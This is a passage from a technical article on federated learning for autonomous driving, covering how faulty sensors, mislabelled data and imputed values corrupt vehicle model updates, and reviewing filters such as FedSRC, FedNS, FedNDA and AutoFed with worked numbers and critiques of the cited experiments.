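# Detecting and excluding faulty model updates from vehicles in federated learning for autonomous driving

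## How vehicles train a shared model and how one faulty vehicle harms it

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices that collected them. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines the changes from all the devices into a new shared model. Google coined the name and first used the method for word prediction on phone keyboards. In the automotive version, the devices, or clients, are vehicles, and the model does part of the driving, such as finding pedestrians in camera images, predicting the paths of other cars or choosing a steering angle.

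Carmakers want federated learning partly because vehicles produce so much data. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) puts the raw data from one connected vehicle at 20 to 40 terabytes a day. A shorter paper by the same group, *A Survey of Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), puts it at one to two terabytes. The estimates differ twentyfold, but to upload even one terabyte a day, each car would need a constant connection of more than 90 megabits per second. A trained model is much smaller. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* (2024) mentions one that takes up 200 megabytes.

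The other reason is privacy. Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, told AI Sweden, the country's centre for applied AI, that the problem concerns both drivers, who may visit sensitive destinations, and the people around the car. The cars Zenseact has already helped to sell are therefore an untapped source of data for the company. Keeping the data on board does not fully protect privacy. The EU's data protection supervisor warns in its briefing *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) that an attacker can infer sensitive information from the updates themselves. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

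Federated learning in real cars is still mostly a research subject. The NVIDIA system comes closest to routine use. By October 2024 it had run in production for over a year and had produced a dozen released driving models, but its two clients are training systems in data centres, each holding a great deal of data, and the cars do no training. In November 2026 the research institute RISE published *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, about a research paper it wrote with Zenseact. The paper covers training object detectors across cars without moving images to a data centre, and passing knowledge from one generation of cars to the next. The two organisations' joint project, Vinnova's *DREAM* (2025), runs until August 2027, and its planned work includes deployment on a testbed. A smaller follow-on research project with NVIDIA, Vinnova's *DART2*, began in June 2026.

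Training on vehicles is limited partly by their hardware. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on small NVIDIA Jetson computers and noted that current transformer-based driving models can need over 16 gigabytes of memory, while a vehicle may have less than 12 available. Vehicles also drive out of network coverage before they finish a training round.

### One round, and one bad number

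A round of federated learning goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to the participating vehicles.
2. Each vehicle trains its copy on its own data. It works out in which direction the model's error grows fastest (the gradient), moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats this over several passes through the data.
3. Each vehicle sends back its new parameters or, what comes to the same thing, its update: the difference between the new parameters and the old. Some systems add artificial noise first, for privacy.
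4. The server combines what it has received into a new shared model, tests it, and starts the next round.

Most systems in the vehicle literature use federated averaging, or FedAvg, for the last step. If vehicle k has trained on nₖ examples, all vehicles together on n, and wₖ stands for the parameters that vehicle k sends, then the new model is

w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Written with updates, where Δₖ = wₖ − w(old), the same rule reads

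w(new) = w(old) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

A vehicle with twice as much data gets twice the weight. The formula has no term for data quality, so bad examples add as much to nₖ as good ones.

In a simple example, five vehicles with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter, currently at 0. Four vehicles are healthy and send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth has a defect and sends 9.0. The four healthy updates average 1.0, but including the fifth raises the average to 2.6. Every car in the fleet then runs on a parameter value more than twice as large as any healthy vehicle's update.

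Further rounds may not repair this. If each vehicle starts from 2.6 and trains until the parameter fits its own data, the healthy vehicles send −1.7, −1.6, −1.6 and −1.5, and the faulty one sends +6.4. These updates add up to zero, so the parameter stays at 2.6 for as long as the faulty vehicle takes part.

A faulty vehicle shifts the shared model by its weight in the average times its distance from the healthy average. In the group of five, that is one fifth of 8.0, or 1.6. In a fleet of 100 equally weighted vehicles, the same fault would shift the model by only 0.08, but a larger fleet does not reliably limit the damage because many vehicles can share a defect. If 20 of the 100 have cameras from the same bad batch or the same software bug, the average is back at 2.6. A vehicle's weight also grows with the amount of data it records, and a stuck camera can record a great many frames. If the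 faulty vehicle in the group of five had recorded twice as much as each of the others, the average would be about 3.7.

Other averaging rules, such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, are designed to limit the effect of outliers. The median of the five numbers is 1.0. But the one-number example makes these rules look more effective than they are, because a real model has millions of parameters. A faulty update to such a model can be of ordinary size but point in a wrong direction, with no single number that stands out as much as the 9.0.

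### Where faulty updates come from

A training example for a driving model pairs an input, usually sensor data, with the answer the model should learn to give, and either can be wrong.

Faulty sensors can corrupt the data a vehicle trains on. If a camera fails or dirt covers its lens, the vehicle trains on images that show little of the road. Miscalibration is harder to notice because every frame looks clean. If a lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances, sits one degree off its assumed angle, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position, and the vehicle trains the shared model to make the same mistake.

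Wrong or missing labels teach the model wrong answers. In data-centre training, people mark the pedestrians and vehicles in each image. A car has nobody on board to do this, and Zenseact said in the same conversation with AI Sweden that it still needs a way to annotate data in the vehicle. If a car labels its images with its own detector, the detector's errors become the training target. Blurred images from a dirty lens may teach a model to cope with blur if the labels are correct, but if the detector missed a pedestrian, the model learns that no pedestrian was there.

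Missing data may also be filled in with estimates, which is called imputation. When a sensor drops out, briefly or permanently, software may substitute the last known value, an average, or another model's output. The shared model is then trained on the estimate as if it were a measurement. In an interview for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a post on a UK government blog, Sikha Pentyala of the University of Washington Tacoma described research on such preparatory steps in federated learning as very limited. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong, two researchers from Liverpool, added in the same post that vehicles or other clients may each prepare their data differently, which can cause failures even when no single client has done anything clearly wrong.

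Finally, the defect can be in the parts that carry out commands, such as the brakes. Chellapandi and colleagues describe federated systems that tune a car's speed controller or estimate road friction to improve braking. Worn brakes slow a car less than they should for a given pedal pressure. A model that learns from pedal pressure and deceleration could then wrongly estimate that the road is slippery, even though all the sensors work.

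### Faults and attacks

These are all faults, meaning that nobody intends them. An attacker corrupts a poisoned update on purpose, for instance by taking over a vehicle and sending false parameters. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit states that there is often "no observable difference" between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data, and the privacy protections that make federated learning attractive also stop the server from checking the data.

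This is the main reason researchers also use faults to test defences designed against attackers. Much of the theory deals with Byzantine failures, in which a participant may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way. A defence that holds against arbitrary deviations should therefore hold against those caused by a broken camera. It also helps that a fault does not adapt to the defence, whereas an attacker who knows the filter can shape an update to fall just below its threshold.

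Defences designed for attackers are an imperfect fit for faulty vehicles, however. They commonly assume that the bad participants are a minority, which is reasonable if each one takes the attacker some effort, but a bad software release can break most of a fleet overnight without any such effort. On the other hand, the owner of a faulty car has every reason to cooperate, so a defence against faults can use the results of the car's tests on its own sensors, which a defence against attackers would have to distrust.

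Competitions have done little to solve this problem. The UK-US prize challenges on privacy-enhancing technologies, whose winners were interviewed for the blog post, gave participants clean data in an agreed format, distributed evenly and at random, with no invalid or poisoned records.

### Why a healthy vehicle can look faulty

Data are never spread evenly and at random across vehicles. One car drives in Phoenix in sunlight, another drives in Seattle in the rain, and a third has a different lidar. Data whose distribution differs between clients are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) simulates 20 vehicles, giving each three recorded segments for training and one for validation from the Waymo Open Dataset, which covers six American cities. This alone makes the vehicles' data differ in city,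 weather, lighting and mix of objects. According to *FedCKA* (2026), such shifts substantially degrade 3D object detection, and earlier federated studies had not systematically separated the effects of location, weather and light.

Vehicles with different data produce different updates. These differences grow because each vehicle takes many local training steps before sending its update. Each step fits its copy of the model more closely to its own roads, making it less suited to the whole fleet.

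The vehicle that sent 9.0 might instead have no defect. If it was the only one of the five that drove through snow, and the parameter should be much higher in snow, excluding it would remove all the fleet's information about snow. The five numbers and their average would be the same in either case, so the server can't use them alone to tell whether the vehicle is faulty. It also needs information from the vehicle, test data of its own, or a record of how that vehicle behaved in earlier rounds.

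Losing a vehicle with unusual data is also worse than losing an average one. *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, a Chalmers University of Technology thesis that uses Zenseact's driving data, is based on the observation that many camera frames are redundant, while those from changed lighting, bad weather or unfamiliar roads contain most of what a model needs to adapt. These frames are the most likely to make a healthy vehicle's update look strange.

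### The two errors of a filter

Any method that decides which updates to keep can make two kinds of error. It can keep a faulty update, which is a missed fault, or reject a healthy vehicle's update as faulty, which is a false exclusion. For a given method, a stricter threshold usually means fewer missed faults but more false exclusions.

Because most vehicles are healthy, even a filter that seems good can exclude more healthy vehicles than faulty ones. With 1,000 healthy vehicles and 10 faulty ones, a filter that catches 90% of the faulty vehicles and wrongly excludes 5% of the healthy ones would remove 9 faulty vehicles and 50 healthy ones. About five out of every six vehicles it excluded would be healthy. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, while a filter that excluded no vehicles would score 99%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of such a filter. The quality of the final model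 is also a poor measure if the test data contain few of the rare conditions that the excluded vehicles had seen.

Chellapandi and colleagues briefly list the need for such filters among the open problems in their 2023 survey. They say that faulty sensors in visual perception and incorrect imputation of missing data can distort what a fleet learns, and they call for "robust diagnostics that can identify and eliminate the updates from these vehicles". They cite no method for this there, although elsewhere they mention OES-Fed, a framework for outlier detection and noise filtering in vehicular networks. They also don't discuss the risk of excluding a vehicle that isn't faulty. Identifying a faulty vehicle and eliminating its update are separate steps. When a fault is only suspected, the server could instead give the update less weight, or wait a round and check again.

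## Judging a vehicle's data before its updates count

It is best to catch a faulty vehicle before it trains the shared model. If onboard software detects that a lidar has slipped out of position, the vehicle can leave out the affected recordings, and the server doesn't have to diagnose the fault from millions of model parameters. Some methods test the sensors. Others test how the shared model behaves on the vehicle's data, but researchers have mostly tested these methods on general image datasets rather than vehicle data.

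### Sensors that disagree

On-board diagnosis relies on more than one measurement of the same quantity. If the wheel sensors measure 10 metres of travel while the lidar's distance to a wall ahead shrinks by 12, at least one of them is wrong. Two sensors aren't enough to tell which, but a third usually is. A physical model can replace the extra sensor. Software predicts where the car should be a moment later from its last known position, speed and steering angle, then compares the prediction with the measurement. The difference, called a residual, is never exactly zero because all sensors are slightly noisy, so the hard part is deciding when it is too large. One solution is to add faults to good recordings at known times and train a classifier to tell the faulty moments from the rest.

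*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis for autonomous vehicles* (2015) used a trained classifier to identify a faulty sensor in KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car. *Comparative Analysis of Centralized and Federated Learning Techniques for Sensor Diagnosis* (El Mawas, Cappelle and colleagues, 2023) combined diagnosis with federated learning, using three small wheeled robots instead of cars. Each robot predicts its position from its wheel sensors, then corrects it using up to four observations, one from a gyroscope, one from a positioning beacon, and lidar sightings of the two other robots. The residual measures how far the corrected position, with its uncertainty, is from the predicted one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. To find the faulty sensor, the software repeats the correction with one or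 two observations left out. A beacon fault affects only the residuals that include the beacon.

The researchers recorded five routes and made ten faulty versions of each, adding drift to the wheel sensors and gyroscopes and a constant offset to the beacon and lidar readings. This gave about an hour of data per robot. The faults lasted 1–3% of a run. The detector was a logistic regression with three parameters. Each robot trained a copy on its own data, and FedAvg combined the copies. On a fault scenario held out for testing, the detector classified 90–96% of moments correctly, within a percentage point of a detector trained on the pooled data.

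Accuracy is a poor measure here too, because faults were rare. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty moments detected, ranged from 0.58 to 0.82. If both kinds of error were equally common, a score of 0.7 would mean that three in ten alarms were false and three in ten faulty moments were missed.

El Mawas and colleagues used the alarms to drop the faulty sensor from the position estimate. A fleet could use the same alarms to keep that sensor's recordings out of training, although the experiment did not do this. Other systems, such as AutoFed, fill in a missing sensor's data.

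A classifier of this kind learns only the faults that its makers inject. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (November 2026) covers a much wider range of camera, lidar and radar faults, with examples on frames from the Boreas driving dataset. These faults include a broken lens, a truncated camera frame, a lidar with a shifted mounting, and a lidar scanning fault combined with fog. But even a complete set of sensor faults would not cover wrong labels, which a car with perfect sensors can also produce. A check has to involve the model to catch those.

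### Leaving the decision to the vehicle

Most filters work on updates that vehicles have already trained and uploaded, so a rejected vehicle has wasted computing time and bandwidth. *Empowering Clients* (Talukder, Rana and colleagues, University of Texas at Arlington, IEEE EDGE 2025) presents FedSRC, short for federated learning with self-regulating clients, in which each client decides before training whether to take part.

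The ideal test of a client is to train the shared model with and without it and see whether including it makes the result worse. For N clients, this takes N + 1 complete training runs. FedSRC instead uses the loss of the current shared model on the client's own data, which the client can compute quickly. The loss measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels. In the Arlington experiments, clients with corrupted data tended to have a higher loss than clients with clean data, though the losses of the two groups overlapped.

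1. The server takes the training losses that clients reported anonymously in the previous round. It computes their median and their spread σ around it, and sends out the cutoff φ = median + α · σ along with the model.
2. Each client adjusts the cutoff to its own data: Φₖ = φ · (1 − β · RHIₖ). RHI, the refined heterogeneity index, is 0 for a client with all classes in equal numbers and approaches 1 for a client with few classes.
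3. The client runs the model on a batch of its data. If the loss is no higher than Φₖ, it trains and uploads an update. Otherwise it sits out the round.

If the median loss is 1.0, the spread 0.4 and α 1.5, the cutoff is 1.6. Talukder and colleagues introduce the index to protect clients with unusual but valid data, and write that a high index makes it easier to take part, but their printed formula makes it harder. With β at 0.5, a client with an index of 0.8 gets a cutoff of 0.96 and is excluded with a loss of 1.2, while a client with evenly spread classes may join with a loss of 1.5. The paper's finding that clients with few classes often had a low loss even when their data were bad could justify a stricter cutoff, but that is not the stated purpose of the index. The index also considers only classes. A car that has driven through snow may have recorded the usual mix of cars and pedestrians,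 in which case its index would not change. FedSRC has a separate safeguard for such clients, which occasionally lets an excluded client take part, for instance in 10% of rounds.

The tests used four datasets, none of them from driving: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and text from Shakespeare. The data was divided among 300 to 3,383 clients, and the researchers corrupted the data of 30% of them with random labels, consistently wrong labels or noisy inputs. Compared with FedAvg, FedSRC raised accuracy from 74.9% to 78.0% on FEMNIST, from 49.9% to 52.4% on Shakespeare, and from 55.2% to 56.8% on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data. It cut the clients' computation by up to 55% and communication by up to 30%, the latter when 60% of clients were bad. Communication falls less because every client still has to download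 the model to test it.

FedSRC had an advantage in the comparison because the researchers tuned α so that 70% of clients took part, which was exactly the share of healthy clients. They also used this information to tune two of the competing methods, but the operator of a real fleet would not have it. In a separate test on FEMNIST, FedSRC with the best value of β excluded about 37% of clients when 30% were bad. Even if it caught every bad client, it wrongly excluded about one in ten healthy ones.

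How well loss works as a measure depends on the fault. Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, compared good and corrupted images held by the same client, so differences between clients cannot explain the results. For wrong labels, the probability that a corrupted image had a higher loss than a good one was 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on photographs of house numbers, where 0.5 is guessing. For image noise, it was only 0.64 on both. The weak result for noise may matter less than it seems, since the noise did not lower the final model's accuracy, whereas wrong labels lowered it by up to 39 percentage points. However, Scott and colleagues tested only one, fairly mild, kind of noise, and other distortions do far more damage.

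### FedNS: scoring clients by their gradients

Li, Funk and colleagues (2024) found in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* that when 15 of 20 clients had heavily blurred or low-contrast images, the accuracy of a FedAvg model fell from 90.1% to 78.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 94.7% to 67.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Their method, Federated Noise-Sifting (FedNS), uses the size of clients' gradients to look for those with distorted images.

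It helps to see what goes into that size. The network turns an image into a list of features h, from which its last layer computes a probability for each class. If p is the probability of the labelled class, then for a single image the absolute values in the last layer's gradient add up to

‖gradient‖₁ = 2 · (1 − p) · ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values. The norm grows when the model is wrong, but also when the features are strong. Suppose a sharp image gives p = 0.5 and features that add up to 40. The norm is then 40. A blurred copy might give p = 0.4 and features that add up to 20, because blur removes the edges that many features respond to. The model does worse on the blurred image, yet the norm falls to 24.

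The formula alone does not guarantee this, since a distortion could also raise the norm. Li and colleagues rely mainly on measurements, in which the gradient norms of clean and noisy clients formed clearly separate distributions. The version of their paper published in January 2025 shows norms between 0 and 500 for CIFAR-10 and between 1,000 and 2,000 for PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. A fixed cutoff would therefore not work across tasks, and FedNS instead compares the clients with each other.

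1. In the first round, every client trains as usual and records the gradient norm for each batch of its images.
2. The server collects these scores and uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the clients into two groups. It treats the group with the higher norms as clean.
3. From then on, the server multiplies the updates of clean clients by α and those of noisy clients by β.

In the notation of FedAvg, the new model is

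w(new) = w(old) + α · Σ(clean) (nₖ / n) · Δₖ + β · Σ(noisy) (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

The best setting was α = 2.0 and β = 0.3. With 5 clean and 15 noisy clients of equal size, these values raise the clean clients' share of the total weight from 25% to 69%.

The researchers distorted images with several kinds of random noise and blur, changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, JPEG compression, and artificial snow, fog and spatter. They also replaced whole images with black patches, random noise or computer-generated patterns while keeping the old labels. For the main comparison, they chose the three most harmful distortions (two types of blur and a change in contrast) and applied them at high severity to every image of the 15 noisy clients. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without and with FedNS. FedNova is an averaging rule that corrects for clients taking different numbers of training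 steps.

| Dataset | FedAvg, similar data | FedAvg, heterogeneous data | FedNova, similar data | FedNova, heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6 → 81.7 | 73.5 → 78.4 | 81.5 → 88.7 | 82.2 → 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.6 → 48.1 | 42.1 → 45.9 | 49.5 → 59.2 | 48.2 → 59.2 |
| PathMNIST | 54.8 → 63.9 | 52.1 → 62.9 | 55.4 → 80.8 | 51.0 → 81.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.1 → 89.6 | 84.7 → 88.5 | 90.7 → 90.6 | 89.7 → 91.5 |
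| EuroSAT | 67.4 → 78.2 | 75.1 → 80.1 | 73.5 → 93.3 | 66.3 → 92.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 24.3 → 27.9 | 22.9 → 25.9 | 28.6 → 48.5 | 27.2 → 46.2 |

The FedNS abstract reports gains of up to 13.68% with similar data and 15.85% with heterogeneous data. These figures closely match the average percentage-point gains with FedNova across the six datasets. With plain FedAvg, which most vehicle studies use, the average gain is about 5 points in both settings. The benefit also shrinks quickly when the faults are milder. When half the images on each noisy client had medium distortion, FedNS added 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

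The most useful result for a fleet is that giving noisy clients less weight worked better than excluding them. With FedNova and heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was 88.3% when noisy clients had a reduced weight (β = 0.3), 82.2% when all clients had normal weights, and 75.3% when noisy clients were removed (β = 0). Exclusion did worse than no filter, presumably because it threw away three quarters of the data, much of it still usable. The printed formula does not rescale the weights to add up to one, so changing β also changes how far the model moves in each round, which may account for part of the difference. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, likewise warn that heavily biased selection can degrade learning.

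With suitable batch sizes, FedNS sorted all 20 clients correctly on CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST, but Li and colleagues report this only for clients with similar data, which is the easy case. K-means also returns two groups whether or not two kinds of client exist, so it would mark some cars as noisy even in a fleet without a fault. FedNS also counts snow and fog as noise. The tests used artificial snow and fog, but a car in real snow might get the same low score.

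Gradient norms have remained in use since. Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, used them to exclude clients. They gave 6 of 30 clients very noisy CIFAR-10 images, and after one probing round kept only clients that scored at least half as high as the top client. Accuracy rose faster and ended higher than without the threshold. They also tested Oort, an older method that prioritizes clients with a high loss on the theory that the model has most to learn from them, and found that it kept selecting the noisy ones. However, their own score grows with the amount of data, so a healthy car with less than half as much data as the top client would be excluded even if its gradients were just as large. *FedAgain* (2026), designed for hospitals that identify kidney stones from images, instead adjusts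 the trust placed in each client. Its tests cover 16 types of corruption, again including fog and snow.

### Wrong labels

Two methods from 2025 deal mainly with mislabelled data, and both reduce a client's weight without excluding it. *Introducing a Quality-Driven Approach for Federated Learning* (2025) presents DQFed, in which each client trains a classifier and a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The client flags an image if the classifier confidently predicts a class other than its label, and the server gives less weight to clients with many flagged images. With 80% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10, DQFed reached an F1 score of 0.63, against 0.48 for FedAvg. In *FedNDA* (Kieu, Fonbonne and colleagues, 2025), each client reports its loss for every class after a warm-up of 10 or 15 rounds, and the server uses these losses to sort the clients into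 two groups. Healthy clients have similar losses, while the losses of clients with wrong labels are scattered. A noisy client's weight depends on how far its losses lie from the healthy average, but never falls below about 37% of a clean client's. FedNDA identified the noisy clients without error when they made up 20–80% of the 20 clients. With 40% noisy clients, it reached 84.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 79.7% for FedAvg. Its lead was even larger with no noisy clients (85.0% to 79.3%), so most of that advantage must come from other parts of the method. Detection seems to have helped more on brain scans, since the lead there was 10.7 points with noisy clients and 4.5 without. *FedSIR* (2026), a later method that also corrects labels, reached 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% label noise, against 68.9% for FedAvg.

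In nearly all of these experiments, the model assigns one class to a whole image. A car's detector has to find many objects in a frame, and the labels may be correct except that they leave out one pedestrian, an error that might hardly affect the average loss. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes telling useful data from data of little value as an unresolved problem for connected cars, and notes that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing solutions.

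The origin of the labels is a bigger problem. Scott and colleagues added wrong labels at random and caution that consistent errors could behave differently. Errors are very consistent when a car labels images with its own copy of the shared detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian is absent from both the label and the model's prediction, so the loss is low and the example passes.

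### Faults that come later, and checks that fail

FedNS, FedNDA and the threshold method of Wilhelm and colleagues score each client only once. A vehicle whose camera cracks after scoring therefore keeps the full weight of a clean client, which in FedNS is almost seven times that of a noisy one, and a vehicle whose faulty camera is replaced keeps its reduced weight. Repeating the scoring every few rounds would add little overhead, but it may not work as well later in training, when gradients are generally smaller.

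The first round may also be too early to judge a client's data. Talukder and colleagues tracked the training losses of clients with bad data and clients with rare but valid data on FEMNIST. The two groups' losses were similar at first and separated only as training went on. This supports testing in every round, as FedSRC does, at least when loss is the measure.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) compares each client's losses with its own earlier losses. In the experiment, a client began to report false losses after a warm-up period. The server detected it from sudden jumps in those losses and reduced its weight for several rounds. A sensor that fails abruptly could cause similar jumps, but a lens that gets a little dirtier every week might not. The server also has to know which client sent each loss, and FedSRC's anonymous reports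 are meant to prevent that.

A car that checks its own data must be trusted to do so correctly. FedSRC assumes that an attacker may tamper with a client's sensors but not with the computer that does the training. With ordinary faults, cheating is less of a concern than a broken check, which can happen if the software release that damages the labels also affects the code that computes the loss. And because the cutoff follows the median, a defect that most cars share is treated as normal. Talukder and colleagues acknowledge that FedSRC may stop working when more than about 60% of clients are bad. Scott and colleagues similarly found that loss became less informative as wrong labels spread. On CIFAR-10, when the number of clients with wrong labels rose from 2 to 8 out of 10, and the share of their images affected rose from 20% to 60%, the probability of ranking a wrong label above a right one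 fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

Newer methods still rely on self-assessment. In *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (November 2026), clients work out how far to trust each of their labels and send the server only the sum of these values and two other small summaries. This helps privacy, but the server can't check the individual values.

Other vehicles could help check a vehicle's data. *Federated fault diagnosis method for collaborative self-diagnosis and cross-robot peer diagnosis* describes robots that jointly train a model to recognise faults from the vibration of their own actuators and also diagnose one another. Cars passing through the same junction could compare what they detect there, but this would not help a car alone on a snowy road.

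## AutoFed: replacing a missing sensor and leaving out outlying models

AutoFed is a system for training a vehicle detector across a fleet. It tries to use incomplete data before it excludes any vehicle's model, because a vehicle with a broken radar still has lidar data that could help the fleet, and so could a scene in which the driver labelled only half of the cars. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, presented the system at the MobiCom conference in *AutoFed*. It combines a training loss that ignores likely vehicles nobody labelled, a network that generates a missing sensor's data, and a selection step in which the server averages only the 40% of models that lie closest together. Its scores are three years old and are a poor guide to what detectors can do now. But the experiments used driving data, unlike most experiments on judging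 clients by their loss or gradients, and they measured what each part contributes.

### The detector and the simulated fleet

AutoFed turns lidar and radar readings into overhead images of the car's surroundings. The lidar image has 36 channels: 35 record whether the laser hit anything at a given height, and one records how strong the reflections were. The radar image has a single channel because this radar does not measure height. Separate networks extract features from the two images, and a step called cross-attention uses each sensor's features to highlight the relevant parts of the other's. The detector first proposes regions that may contain a vehicle, then classifies them and adjusts the boxes around them. Zheng and colleagues left out cameras, partly because a front view does not fit an overhead image.

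All the data in AutoFed's main experiments came from one car driving around Oxford. AutoFed gave each of 20 simulated vehicles 2,000 random samples from a training set of 40,000, and kept another 10,000 for testing. It made the vehicles differ by removing labels, removing one sensor's data, and simulating fog, rain and snow. The vehicles therefore all have the same sensors in the same positions, and none has a sensor that keeps running but gives wrong readings. AutoFed does not mention separating the training and test recordings by location. The radar scans four times a second, so if the frames were split at random, many test frames would be near-copies of training frames.

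The scores below are average precision (AP), which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both the share of detections that are correct and the share of vehicles that the detector finds. Unless stated otherwise, a detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap in at least half of the total area they cover.

### Vehicles that nobody labelled

Zheng and colleagues expect the driver or a passenger to label vehicles during the trip, much as Waze users report hazards while navigating. They treat these labels as reliable but incomplete. Missing labels do harm because training treats every unlabelled region as background. If the network gives such a region probability p of containing a vehicle, the standard cross-entropy loss is −log(1 − p). The loss is 0.05 for a patch of empty road with p = 0.05, but 3.0, about 60 times as much, for an unlabelled car with p = 0.95. Training therefore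 penalizes the network more the more confidently it recognizes an unlabelled car. In a test of a single model on 1,000 samples, half of them with missing labels, precision and recall were about 20% lower than with complete labels, and both began to decline after the 20th pass through the data.

AutoFed changes the loss in the first stage of the detector:

loss = 0, if p > p(th) and p\* = 0

loss = −p\* · log p − (1 − p\*) · log(1 − p), otherwise

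Here p\* is 1 for a labelled vehicle and 0 for background, and p(th) is a threshold. If the network's confidence that an unlabelled region contains a vehicle is high enough, the formula leaves that region out of training. AutoFed calls this pseudo-labelling, although the formula adds no label and only stops the network from learning to classify the region as background.

Zheng and colleagues' explanation of the threshold contradicts their formula. Under the formula, a very low threshold would cause nearly all unlabelled regions to be ignored, including empty road, and a very high one would restore the standard loss. They describe the reverse, with a low threshold giving the standard loss and a high one causing too much real background to be ignored. Their measurements fit the description better. AP is about 0.70 with a threshold of zero, close to the 0.707 that AutoFed scored with the standard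 loss. It rises to 0.73 at 0.1 and falls to almost zero at 0.3. Perhaps the software ignores a region when p exceeds 1 − p(th), so that 0.1 stands for 90% confidence. This would explain the first two values but not the drop at 0.3. Implementing the printed formula with a threshold of 0.1 would mean ignoring every unlabelled region to which the network gave more than a 10% chance of being a vehicle.

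Another pair of numbers seems to be reversed. The paper reports an AP of 0.57 with the standard loss and 0.40 with the new one in the single-model test, yet presents the result as a success for the new loss. Zheng and colleagues repeated the numbers in the same order in their conference slides.

The new loss gives the network's prediction priority over the label, which the researchers consider reasonable once the shared model has learned from labels that are good on average. This could reinforce errors caused by a faulty sensor. If a lidar produces false echoes that the network takes for a car, the correct label, "background", would help the network unlearn the mistake, but the loss ignores that label. The loss also still treats a car as background if both the driver and the network overlook it.

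### Zeros or generated data

The simplest way to handle a missing sensor is zero-filling, which replaces its image with zeros. But zeros in a radar image also mark places that return no echo, so a failed radar looks the same as an empty road. Zheng and colleagues trained a single model on 1,000 samples, a quarter of them without radar and a quarter without lidar. With zero-filling, precision was more than 20% lower than with complete data, and recall was more than 10% lower.

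AutoFed instead uses an autoencoder to generate the missing sensor's data. When the radar is missing, the autoencoder compresses the lidar image and builds a plausible radar image from the result. When the lidar is missing, it does the reverse. In the single-model test, the autoencoder raised AP from about 0.4 to about 0.5, and training converged in about 5 passes instead of 10 to 15. The autoencoder added less than 5% to the computation. In the full federated system, AP was 0.731 with the autoencoder and 0.692 without it.

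Zheng and colleagues trained the autoencoder beforehand on another 20,000 samples from Oxford, half as many as the whole simulated fleet had, and left it unchanged during federated training. A carmaker would have to collect such data centrally, for instance with its own test cars. The need for this data also weakens the case for comparing the autoencoder only with zero-filling. The researchers rule out filling the gap with average values because the vehicles have no access to statistics for the whole fleet, but a carmaker with 20,000 samples could also compute an average radar image from them and send it to every car. The paper does not show how much better the autoencoder would perform than this average image.

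Tests outside vehicle detection suggest that predicting missing sensor data can bring only a small gain over simple filling. *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity* (2026) uses wearable-sensor data to compare filling gaps with average values and filling them with a regression that predicts the missing readings from sensors that always work. With 35% of the data missing, the regression raised the F1 score at the worst-performing site from 0.858 to 0.875 on one dataset and from 0.778 to 0.783 on another.

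In *FedMobile*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2025) compared their own system with AutoFed. On MHAD, a dataset of human movement, a simpler federated method with zero-filling beat AutoFed at all six rates of missing data, from 20% to 90%, but by at most 0.7 percentage points. On FLASH, a driving-related dataset divided among 210 clients, AutoFed's accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher than that of the best zero-filling method. FedMobile, which reconstructs missing features with help from the other clients, scored 1 to 4 points higher than AutoFed. These tests measured accuracy rather than the AP of a vehicle detector, and AutoFed's designers had built it for lidar and radar, so the comparison is better evidence of the general value of imputation than of AutoFed's performance on the road.

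AutoFed also does not detect faulty sensors. A vehicle generates radar or lidar data only when that sensor delivers none. A lidar that has slipped out of position or has a dirty window still delivers data, so AutoFed trains on them as usual. The autoencoder could replace these data only if an on-board check first detected the fault and discarded them. AutoFed then gives the generated data the same weight as measured data. *Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation* (2026) describes a system for medical images and text that instead estimates how uncertain the generated features are and gives less weight to clients with uncertain ones. When 80% of clients had no text, the system scored 5.4 points higher than standard imputation with FedAvg, and the weighting accounted for 2.8 of those points.

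### Driving on one sensor

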